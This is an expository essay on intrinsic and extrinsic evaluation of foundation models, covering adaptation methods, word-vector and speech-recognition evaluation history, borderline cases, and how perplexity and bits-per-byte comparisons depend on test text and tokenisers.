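# Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation of foundation models, and why neither measures overall quality

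## What a foundation model is and why models are evaluated

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. Their examples were BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words; GPT-3, which continues a text when given its beginning; and CLIP, which learns to match captions with images. They rejected the term "general-purpose model" because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished, like a foundation that other people build on.

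Before foundation models became common, developers usually trained a separate model for each task on hand-labelled examples, and the cost of labelling limited how much data they could use. Self-supervised learning removes that limit by taking the labels from the data itself. For example, a model can learn to predict a word that has been deleted from a sentence. A developer can therefore train one model on a very large body of raw data, a stage called pretraining, and adapt it afterwards.

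### From raw text to two finished models

Most companies publish little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 language models, so outsiders can follow one of them from raw text to finished model.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult sites, documents of unusable length and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The team sampled from these, favouring pages that an automatic classifier rated high in quality, and added academic papers, computer code, mathematical pages and encyclopaedia articles. The final mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. A token is a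 chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its main pretraining run repeated this step over 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each followed, the first with more mathematics, code and question answering, and the second with mostly long documents.

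Pretraining produces a base model, which has not yet been adapted. It has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France and getting back more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because a quiz question on a web page is usually followed by another. The model continues the text because that is all its training rewarded.

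Ettinger and colleagues then made two products from the same base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and briefly, for chat and for calling other software. Both went through post-training, in which the developer adapts a base model before release. This had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses. Preference tuning shows it pairs of responses and trains it towards the better one. Reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks and reinforces the behaviour that scores well. For the 32-billion-weight Think model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised processors.

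Those nine days, and a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on fewer processors, made a large difference. The base model scored 43.8 on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems, and the final Think model scored 96.2. The scores come from different test suites, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much post-training improved the model.

Other developers arrange the stages differently. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, according to Verma. The boundary of pretraining is also unclear. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token middle stage, often called midtraining, included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition. A current base model may therefore have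 already trained on a lot of task material, so "unadapted" is a matter of degree.

The public uses models through larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

### The main kinds of adaptation

Post-training is one form of adaptation, which is any process that fits a base model to a task. Customers and researchers also adapt models, and their options depend on how much of the model they can access and how much data they have.

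To prompt a model, the user writes a description of the task, often with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. This doesn't change the model itself. Prompting with examples is called in-context learning, and a handful of examples is enough. The user only needs to be able to send text and read the output. Even a small cue can help. For example, adding "TL;DR" to the end of an article improves a language model's summary of it.

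To build a linear probe, the user trains a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of a set of labelled examples. Each representation is a long list of numbers, and the classifier compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold. The model's own weights stay frozen. The user needs access to the representations.

Fine-tuning continues training on data for the new task and updates the model's weights. Full fine-tuning requires access to all the weights, enough memory to adjust them, and usually more labelled data than prompting does. Variants that need fewer resources train only a small part of the model or a few added components. Bommasani and colleagues report that these variants sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating one-thousandth as many parameters.

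Reinforcement learning can also adapt a model by updating its weights, but instead of worked answers it uses a way of scoring the model's attempts, such as a program that checks a mathematical result. It works only if some attempts already score better than others. When Verma first trained a model to use a search engine, every attempt failed the format check, so every attempt earned the same reward and there was nothing to reinforce. After supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and the model began to learn from the reward.

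A model's provider often decides what access others have to it. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface that returned only its output, outside users could prompt the model but could not fine-tune its weights themselves. Two groups may therefore study the same model with quite different tools.

### Objective, loss and held-out data

The training objective is the function that training minimises. For a model like Olmo 3, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and its value is called the loss. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the loss on "Paris" is small if the model gave that word a probability of 90% and large if it gave it 1%. The loss is averaged over many tokens, and a lower average is better. Perplexity, which is often quoted for language models, is a transformed version of this average. BERT and CLIP have other objectives because their training problems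 are different.

A low loss on the training text proves little by itself, since large models can memorise passages and reproduce them word for word. Developers therefore also compute the loss on data they kept out of training, which is called the test loss. Keeping test data out of training takes some care with web text, because many pages are duplicated. Exact copies made up 67% of Olmo 3's web documents after the first filters, so a passage that a developer sets aside at random may well have a copy in the training set.

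The same precaution applies to benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues used several dozen of them to guide development. They ran four others only after the model was finished, to check whether they had tuned their choices to the first set.

### Three purposes of evaluation

Why measure a foundation model at all? Bommasani and colleagues give three purposes, and find that adaptability gets in the way of each.

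One reason to evaluate models is to track progress, which means comparing them with one another. To choose the proportions of their training mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million weights, each on a different blend, and compared the scores. Finished models are harder to compare, because a foundation model has to be adapted before it can perform most tasks, and two teams may adapt theirs in different ways. If one chatbot beats another, the difference may come from the base model or from the post-training. Teams also put different amounts of effort into adaptation. The Olmo team tried four learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) in the supervised stage alone, and a team with fewer processors might have tried one.

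Evaluation also helps people understand what a model does and how well it does it on different kinds of input. Testers normally have to decide beforehand what to look for, but foundation models acquire skills that no one planned. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt, although OpenAI had neither trained it specifically for this nor expected it. A test plan based on what GPT-2 could do would probably have missed this important ability.

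The remaining purpose is documentation, which summarises a model's behaviour for people who make decisions about it, such as application developers, auditors and policymakers. Writing a useful summary requires knowing what the reader means to do with the model. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) points out that the firm that provides a foundation model and the firm that adapts it may be different, so the provider may never learn of many uses. OpenAI's documentation for CLIP, for example, declared facial recognition out of scope, but the model had learned rich facial features and others could still use it for that purpose. The problem has not eased with experience, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk.

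These difficulties are the reason for separating intrinsic evaluation, which measures the foundation model itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures the task-specific systems built from it.

### Pretraining loss and minimal adaptation loss

The theory chapter of the same Stanford report puts the relation between the base model and its later uses into symbols. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the distribution of data used in pretraining, such as natural text. If $\ell_{\text{pre}}(x;\theta)$ is the loss on one input $x$, the pretraining loss is its average over the whole distribution:

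$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{pre}}}\left[\ell_{\text{pre}}(x;\theta)\right]$$

No one can compute this average exactly, because the distribution includes text that no one has collected. The test loss on held-out data from the same distribution estimates it. Bommasani and colleagues write $\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}$ for the weights that pretraining actually produces, meaning the base model.

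Now take a downstream task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Let $\gamma$ stand for the numbers that adaptation is free to choose, and $L_{\text{adapt}}(\gamma, \hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}})$ for the average error on the task once it has chosen them. The minimal adaptation loss is the lowest value that this error can reach:

$$L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}}(\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}) = \min_{\gamma}\; L_{\text{adapt}}(\gamma, \hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}) \quad \text{subject to } \gamma \in \Gamma \text{ and } C(\gamma;\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}) \le c_0$$

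The set $\Gamma$ contains the choices of $\gamma$ that the adaptation method allows, and the condition $C \le c_0$ limits how complex the adaptation can be. With a linear probe, $\gamma$ is the list of weights in the small classifier, and $C$ could be a measure of their size. With full fine-tuning, $\gamma$ includes every weight in the model, and the limit represents fine-tuning's tendency to stay near its starting point.

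In practice, the person adapting the model has only a limited sample of reviews and will not find the best $\gamma$. Their system's error on new reviews is at most the minimal adaptation loss plus a generalisation error, which accounts for the limited sample. Ordinary learning theory already studies the generalisation error. The minimal adaptation loss is the part that depends on what the base model learned in pretraining.

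One pass over held-out text gives an estimate of a model's pretraining loss. But minimal adaptation loss depends on the task, the adaptation method and the cap, so a single base model has many values of it. Experiments can't measure these values directly, because each experiment shows how well one particular adaptation did, and there may always be a better choice of $\gamma$ that no one tried.

Bommasani and colleagues then ask when a small pretraining loss implies a small minimal adaptation loss, and why. Standard theory explains why a model that does well on a sample should do well on more data of the same kind, but here the data and usually the objective change between pretraining and adaptation. The answer may also depend on the model's architecture. Proofs existed in 2021 for particular cases. One, by Arora and colleagues, bounds the minimal adaptation loss by the pretraining loss for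 contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to related inputs. The proof relies on assumptions about the data that later work relaxed. The framework doesn't cover in-context learning, because prompting adjusts no parameters and minimises no loss. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that the objective that best guarantees successful adaptation may differ from the one that pretraining minimises.

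## Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation defined

Since the early 1990s, well before foundation models, researchers in language technology (software for translating, transcribing and searching text) have distinguished between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation measures how well a system does its own job, and extrinsic evaluation measures how useful it is to the people and programs that use it.

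### Origins in language technology

Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) reviewed tests of translation systems and other language software in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, and concluded that evaluators needed to take proper account of the tasks and settings in which systems work. Their 1996 book of the same title defines intrinsic and extrinsic criteria, as quoted in *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report on a talk by Spärck Jones. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective. Extrinsic criteria relate to its function, meaning its role in a larger "set-up" made up of the system and the setting in which people use it. For a translation program, translation quality is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can correct the translation is an extrinsic one.

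The label therefore depends on what the evaluator includes in the system being evaluated. If the system includes the editors, the speed at which they and the program produce a final translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the translation's value to its readers is an extrinsic one. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), Spärck Jones imagined a program called PlanS that teaches architecture students to design houses and answers their typed questions. A test of how quickly students learn with PlanS is intrinsic if the evaluator is assessing the program and its students together, because the purpose of the two together is teaching. If the evaluator is assessing only the part that interprets typed questions, the same learning speeds are extrinsic evidence.

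It was less clear how the distinction applied to generic systems, which developers could build into many applications. Spärck Jones argued that intrinsic tests of such a system had limited value and that it needed extensive extrinsic testing in a variety of environments. The 1996 book went further, holding that evaluators must tie a generic system to a task before they can evaluate it meaningfully. Walter (1998) disagreed in *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, a review of the book, arguing that the book's own method could reveal a generic system's limits before anyone applied it and show which classes of task it would suit. A similar disagreement arose over foundation models.

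### Perplexity and word error rate

Speech recognition is the simplest case because the language model's purpose was clear. A recogniser combines an acoustic model, which scores how well the sounds fit each word, with a language model, which scores how likely the words are in that order. The language model helps the recogniser choose "I will be back soonish" over "I will be bassoon dish", an example from the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

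Jurafsky and Martin define an intrinsic metric as one that measures a model's quality independently of any application. For language models the usual metric is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to held-out text. Extrinsic evaluation measures how well an application performs when it uses the model. To compare two language models for speech recognition, for example, a researcher runs the recogniser once with each model and compares the transcripts, usually by word error rate, which is roughly the share of words the recogniser gets wrong. Jurafsky and Martin call extrinsic evaluation the only way to know whether an improvement helps with the task, but they also recommend an intrinsic metric because running large systems from end to end is often very expensive.

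Perplexity was a fairly good substitute for word error rate in two studies of speech recognition. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes an experiment in which Lee and Chen changed the language model but kept the acoustic models and test recordings the same. A model with a perplexity of 110 gave 7.4% word errors, and one with a perplexity of 58 gave 5.1%. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) built 50 language models of several types and found a correlation of 0.955 between perplexity and word error rate.

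They also built two models with the same perplexity, 134.4, but different error rates, 37.9% and 39.3%. One was an ordinary model that predicted each word from the two before it. The other blended many small models, each specialised in a topic or style. Clarkson and Robinson explained that perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the words that actually occur. A recogniser also has to reject wrong words that sound right, so it matters how the model spreads the remaining probability among them. When they added a term for that spread, the rank correlation with word error rate rose from 0.955 to 0.965. The gain was small, and researchers had reason to prefer the new measure only because they knew how the recogniser would use the model.

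### Word vectors

Word vectors were closer to foundation models because developers trained them once on raw text and reused them in many systems. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and after training, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

The standard intrinsic test of word vectors used human ratings of word pairs. In one popular set, WS-353, people gave "money" and "cash" 9.15 out of 10 for similarity. Testers ranked the pairs by how close their two vectors were, then correlated this ranking with the human one. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) listed the method's weaknesses. WS-353 rates "cup" and "coffee" as more similar than "car" and "train", although a car and a train are both vehicles and a cup is only related to coffee. It includes only the financial meaning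 of "bank". The sets were small, about 781 pairs on average, and had no separate portion for tuning, so researchers who adjusted their vectors to score well were tuning on the test data.

Faruqui and colleagues cited two studies from 2015 that found no strong correlation between similarity scores and performance in tasks such as parsing and sentiment analysis. They recommended comparing vectors on the downstream task itself until someone found a better intrinsic test. Rankings would then differ by task, but they did not think this was necessarily a problem, because vectors may capture different kinds of information.

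Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, tested the link directly. They trained nine sets of vectors on 3.8 billion words of text, varying only the window size from 1 to 30 (the number of neighbouring words on each side that the training algorithm considers). They scored every set on eight similarity benchmarks. Then they fed the same vectors into a small neural network and trained it to label parts of speech, divide sentences into phrases, and find names. They kept the vectors frozen while the network learned, to bring out the differences between them.

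As the window grew from 1 to 30, the intrinsic score on WS-353 rose from 0.62 to 0.70, while the extrinsic score for dividing sentences into phrases fell from 91.4 to 86.0. Six of the eight benchmarks correlated negatively with all three tasks, so choosing vectors by any of those six would have given worse results than choosing at random. A seventh, MTurk-771, had weak positive correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. Only SimLex-999 predicted the task results well, with correlations from 0.85 to 1.00.

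Chiu and colleagues attributed the difference to what the benchmarks measure. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of 1 around "discovers" includes only "scientist" and "star", which indicate the word's grammatical role. A wider window adds "telescope", which indicates the topic. Most of the benchmarks give high ratings to words that share a topic, whereas SimLex-999 separates real similarity from association, and the three tasks depend mostly on grammatical role. This explanation also limits the result, because the nine sets differed in window size and all three tasks were of the kind that benefits from a narrow window. On a task such as sorting articles by subject, the other benchmarks might well have predicted performance better.

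*A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) likewise reports that intrinsic and extrinsic scores for word vectors do not correlate. Later researchers tried to improve the intrinsic test. *Just Rank* (2022) proposed EvalRank, a measure that considers only highly similar pairs, and checked it against ten downstream tasks with more than 60 models.

The problem was wider than word vectors. Belz (2009), in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, complained that nearly all evaluation in language technology had become intrinsic, and collected cases where intrinsic and extrinsic tests disagreed. In one study, doctors rated graphs of medical data more highly than written descriptions, but made better diagnoses from the descriptions. In another study of 15 systems that generate language, eight intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but their correlations with three measures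 of how well people performed a task using the output were negative or not significant. Agreement among intrinsic measures is therefore weak evidence that any of them tracks usefulness. As a cheaper alternative to constant extrinsic testing, Belz suggested checking each intrinsic measure once against real applications before relying on it.

### The definitions for foundation models

Bommasani and colleagues extended the two terms to foundation models. They define intrinsic evaluation as evaluation of the foundation model itself, and describe it as "inherently divorced from a specific task" because such a model serves no particular task. Extrinsic evaluation is evaluation of task-specific models, and is "necessarily dependent on both the foundation model and the adaptation mechanism".

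A speech researcher could check perplexity against word error rate because the language model was going into a recogniser. A foundation model has no fixed use, so there is no single application against which to check an intrinsic measure. Schneider says intrinsic evaluation is hard because the model's applications are often unclear at the time of testing. Walter hoped to describe a generic system before anyone applied it. Such a description has become a practical need, but Spärck Jones's doubt about whether it is worth much still stands.

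The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation had also moved. In 2009, Belz counted comparing a translation system's output with a human translation as intrinsic, because the comparison involves no reader who uses the translation. Under the 2021 definitions, the same comparison is extrinsic, because the translation system is a task-specific model adapted from a foundation model. Both usages follow the principle in the 1996 book, but the 2021 definitions apply it to the foundation model. Readers of both older and newer papers can easily take "extrinsic" to mean a test with real users, but many extrinsic evaluations of foundation models involve none.

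### Two routes to intrinsic evaluation

The obvious intrinsic measure is test loss. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that it had worked well for language models but doubted it would be enough, because it cannot easily be used to compare models with different training objectives and matters only if it tracks things people care about. They proposed two other approaches and expected evaluators to need both.

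One way to estimate intrinsic quality is from broad extrinsic results. The evaluator adapts a foundation model to many tasks, measures each resulting system, and combines the scores. Since all the systems share the same base model, their joint performance should reflect its quality, but they often share other things too. If one team adapts a model to 20 tasks with the same well-tuned recipe, the recipe also contributes to all 20 scores. Bommasani and colleagues similarly objected that, because adaptation contributes to the combined score, a developer who has changed the pretraining data can't easily tell from that score whether the change helped. They added that a policymaker may learn little from a total on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and may even be misled by it.

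Intrinsic evaluation measures properties of the foundation model directly, including specific capabilities and biases. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Bommasani and colleagues suggested borrowing from tests that psychologists use on people, such as measures of language comprehension and social bias. Their main argument for intrinsic evaluation was that OpenAI's researchers identified in-context learning by exploring GPT-3 itself, and conventional task benchmarks offered no clear way to find it. Direct measures could also show that a new model is promising before anyone has worked out how to adapt it.

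They acknowledged that the mechanics of direct evaluation were unclear, and said that evaluators would have to establish that direct measures are trustworthy, perhaps mainly through predictive validity, the degree to which a measure predicts related downstream outcomes. Evaluators would then need extrinsic results to know which intrinsic measures deserve attention. The word-vector studies support this caution, since the similarity benchmarks looked reasonable but most of them correlated negatively with downstream performance.

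In a footnote in the same chapter, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a direct evaluation may still involve turning the property into a task and specialising the model to perform it, but that its aim is to measure the foundation model as directly as possible. So although the definition of intrinsic evaluation excludes tasks, the footnote allows them when the evaluator has this aim.

### Five borderline cases

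Suppose an evaluator computes the average next-token loss of several base models on the same collection of court judgments. This measurement is intrinsic because nobody has written a prompt or adjusted any weights. It still depends somewhat on a task, because the evaluator chose legal text for a reason. Jurafsky and Martin advise choosing test text that matches the intended use, such as chemistry lectures for a model that will transcribe them. The choice of text can change how the models rank. Bommasani and colleagues cite a model pretrained only on legal documents that classified and labelled legal text better than BERT, even though BERT had learned from much more varied material. A loss on court judgments is therefore best described as an intrinsic measure of performance in one domain, not of the model in general.

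A multiple-choice benchmark involves a little adaptation. The tester gives a base model each question, computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as its choice. The questions, prompt layout and scoring rule are the same for every model, and the model again varies. But the scoring rule involves decisions that don't depend on the model. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to be less probable, and the tester has to decide whether to correct for length. If the tester wants to know how much the base model has learned about a subject such as anatomy, the test is intrinsic in the looser sense that the footnote allows. The model doesn't have to behave like a question-answering system, because the tester chooses the answer from its probabilities.

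A tester can also give the base model the question without any options or examples and grade what it writes. The wording of the question stays the same while the model varies. The output also varies if the tester samples at random. A base model may respond to a quiz question with more quiz questions, as Verma's example showed, and lose the mark even if it would complete the sentence "The capital of France is" correctly. The score therefore depends on both what the model has absorbed and how well this wording draws out an answer. Schneider cites a finding that adding "Let's think step by step." to the input significantly improved results on various benchmarks, with no change to the model.

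Whether this counts as adaptation depends on what the word means. Schneider notes that foundation models can perform many tasks without any change to their parameters, and if adaptation means changing parameters, the test is intrinsic. Bommasani and colleagues also count a prompt that describes the task as adaptation. Their definition fits better here, because the prompt has to get a program that continues text to answer questions. The result is therefore extrinsic, although the prompt adapts the model about as little as possible.

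A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the outputs of a base model whose weights stay frozen. To compare base models, the tester uses the same labelled examples, type of classifier and training procedure for each, but fits the classifier's weights afresh. Researchers have called this kind of test both intrinsic and extrinsic. Chiu and colleagues trained a small network on top of frozen vectors and called the result extrinsic, while Bommasani and colleagues used probing as their comparison for direct, intrinsic measurement. The right label depends on the purpose of the test. If the tester wants a program that sorts film reviews, the probe's accuracy is an extrinsic result. If the tester wants to know whether the model's representations distinguish singular from plural nouns, the result is intrinsic, because the probe is only a way to measure those representations. An intrinsic result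 is reliable only if the classifier is simple. A larger one, such as Chiu and colleagues' network with its hidden layer of 300 units, can learn part of the task itself, which makes its score weaker evidence about the base model.

The last case is a benchmark run on a released chat model. The questions and grading stay the same from one company's model to another's, but the base model, the data and methods of post-training, and sometimes the surrounding software differ. The result is clearly extrinsic as evidence about the base model. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, for instance, come from one base model, so a difference between their scores must come from what the developers did afterwards. A customer choosing a chat model may not care about any of this. For that customer the released model is the whole system, so a benchmark of its answers is intrinsic in the older sense of the term. An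 extrinsic evaluation would measure whether the customer's staff do better work with the model.

### Dichotomy or degree

As measures of a base model's quality, these cases differ in how much adaptation the score includes, so they do not fall neatly into two groups. The loss on court judgments includes none, the multiple-choice test includes a fixed prompt, the probe includes a fitted classifier, and the chat model's score includes weeks of further training. This order is only approximate, since a few words in a prompt can change a score a lot while fitting a classifier may change it little. But it is more informative than the two labels, because the more adaptation a score includes, the less certain it is that a difference between two scores comes from the base models.

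The amount of adaptation does not fully determine whether an evaluation is intrinsic or extrinsic. The choice of data can tie an evaluation to a particular use even without adaptation, as with the court judgments, and one score can support both kinds of claim, as with the probe. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" therefore apply more accurately to the evaluator's claim, about either the base model or the system built from it, and adaptation in the score is better treated as a matter of degree. An evaluator who makes a claim about the base model then has to say what adaptation the score includes and why that adaptation does not account for the result.

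## Test loss and the conditions for comparing two values of it

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (November 2026) argued that companies should compare their models by test loss, expressed as perplexity, and build shared safety standards on it. Test loss is measured without adapting the model. Whether two values of it are comparable depends on how the tester obtained them.

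### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a tester calculates the loss. The tester gives the model "I really like", finds the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative logarithm of that probability. Repeating this for every token and averaging the results gives the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$:

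$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and with a logarithm to base 2 it is the bit. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Bits per byte takes the total loss over the text, converts it to bits and divides by the number of bytes $B$ that the text occupies in a file, where a plain English letter takes one byte:

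$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} \qquad\qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{T \cdot L}{B\,\ln 2}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their losses are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so the average loss is 5/3, or about 1.67 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power 1.67, or about 3.2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If the three tokens take up 12 bytes, the same total loss is 5/12, or about 0.42 bits per byte.

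The loss on a single token has no upper limit. It is 6.6 bits for a token the model gives a probability of 1% and about 20 bits for one it gives a probability of one in a million, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the average.

### Loss as compression

Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, similarly describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Arithmetic coding makes the connection exact, because it turns any next-token predictor into a compression program.

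Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) demonstrates arithmetic coding with the largest version of GPT-2 and a two-sentence passage about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The method divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as the token's probability. GPT-2 gave the passage's first token, "In", a probability of 1.69%, and its segment runs from 0.2803 to 0.2972. The method then divides that segment in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the passage. The final segment is as wide as the probability of the whole passage, about $4 \times 10^{-60}$. Given any number inside it, someone with the same model can recover the passage by repeating the divisions.

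Writing down such a number takes about 197 bits, which is the model's total loss on the passage, 136.7 nats, in another unit. The uncompressed text occupies 231 bytes, or 1,848 bits, so GPT-2 compresses it to about 0.85 bits per byte. (The saving leaves out the model, which both sender and receiver must already have and which is vastly larger than the passage.)

The loss is spread very unevenly across tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has no single token for "unicorns", so it splits the word into "unic" and "orns". The model gave "orns" a probability of 99.96% after "unic", so that token added almost nothing to the loss. It gave "scientist" a probability of 0.01%, which added about 13 bits.

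### The unknown floor

Even a perfect predictor could not bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. Let $P$ stand for the true distribution of the text and $Q$ for the model's predictions. The expected loss has two parts:

$$H(P,Q) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(P)$, is the uncertainty in the text itself and the lowest loss any model can reach. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the additional loss from the model's errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

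A test estimates the sum but cannot separate its parts because, as Skeptric explains, nobody knows the true distribution. A tester could in principle estimate that distribution by counting which tokens follow a given context, but a context of more than several words hardly ever occurs twice, so there is usually only one token to count.

A model that gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance of coming next has a loss of 3.32 bits per digit on both a list of random digits and the decimal expansion of pi. That is the lowest expected loss possible on the random digits, but the lowest possible loss on pi is zero, because a short program can calculate each digit exactly.

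A tester can still compare two models on the same text, because the floor is the same for both and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The difference in loss therefore estimates the difference in divergence. But without knowing the floor, the tester cannot say what fraction of the remaining error the better model has removed. If one model scores 1.0 bits per byte and another 0.9, the second has halved the error if the floor is 0.8, but removed only an eighth of it if the floor is 0.2.

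The same gap affects any fixed threshold. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity enters a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, extrapolating from what earlier models could do at higher values. The number alone is not enough to tell how much predictable structure a model at 0.68 still has to learn.

### The same held-out text

The floor cancels only if both models are tested on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have published loss curves, used different data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) says that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that each laboratory measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not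 their heights.

Texts on the same subject can also give very different results. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *Paloma* that one model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, although the two collections overlap. A model that gave every token an equal chance would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, usually 200,000 at most, so this model did worse than blind guessing on the second collection. The model's knowledge of science can hardly explain a gap that large. Magnusson and colleagues warn that differences between domains can come from how collectors processed the text as well as from how it was written.

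Paloma is a benchmark for finding such differences. It divides text from 16 sources into 546 domains, including 100 Reddit communities and 100 programming languages, using labels such as web addresses and file types. The target was about 100,000 tokens per domain, because perplexity scores vary more on smaller samples. The paper also trains six models of 1 billion weights, each on about 150 billion tokens. The models have the same vocabulary and training settings, and differ only in which of six popular collections of text they learn from.

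Models trained only on Common Crawl had unexpected gaps in many domains, and in some domains their perplexity did not improve consistently as they were trained on more text. A single average over all the text would have hidden both problems. Such an average also gives little weight to rare words, because a small number of very common strings accounted for most of the loss.

Average loss over several domains depends on the proportion of each in the test set. Suppose model A scores 1.5 bits per byte on prose and 1.0 on code, while model B scores 1.7 on prose and 0.7 on code. On a test set that is 80% prose and 20% code, A has the lower loss, 1.40 against 1.50. On a set that is half prose and half code, B has the lower loss, 1.20 against 1.25. Neither mixture is the correct one for a model with no fixed use.

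A lower loss is not desirable in every domain. Paloma includes posts from 4chan and Gab, two forums where hate speech is common, and a lower loss on those posts means that the model has learned more of that kind of language. It also includes tweets in African-American and white-aligned English, so that testers can check whether a model predicts one dialect better than the other.

How much the choice of text changes the ranking of current models is an open question. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's choice of code confounds its curve, since recent models train on more code than older ones did. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov computed log-perplexity for the base models of 19 openly released reasoning models, from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. He used web pages, code and miscellaneous text, with a mixture of three datasets for each. Results on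 the three mixtures correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that the choice of code probably does not matter much. Results on the nine individual datasets also correlated, but not always as strongly, as one would expect from Paloma. Because the models vary widely in strength, results could correlate strongly even if two models of similar strength changed places, and a shared limit would have to settle comparisons between such models.

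### The same unit

Two models tested on the same text can still have losses in different units, because each has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, model A might cut a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and model B into 400.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity per token | 2.46 | 1.82 |
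| Total loss (nats) | 225 | 240 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.346 |

Model B's loss per token is a third lower than model A's, but its total loss on the text is 240 nats, compared with 225 for model A, so model A is the better predictor.

Splitting words into shorter tokens lowers the average loss per token by adding easy predictions, without changing the total loss. In the unicorn passage, GPT-2's loss was about 11.4 bits on "unic" and almost zero on "orns", an average of 5.7 bits per token. If the whole word had been one token with the same probability, the total would have been the same but the average would have been 11.4 bits.

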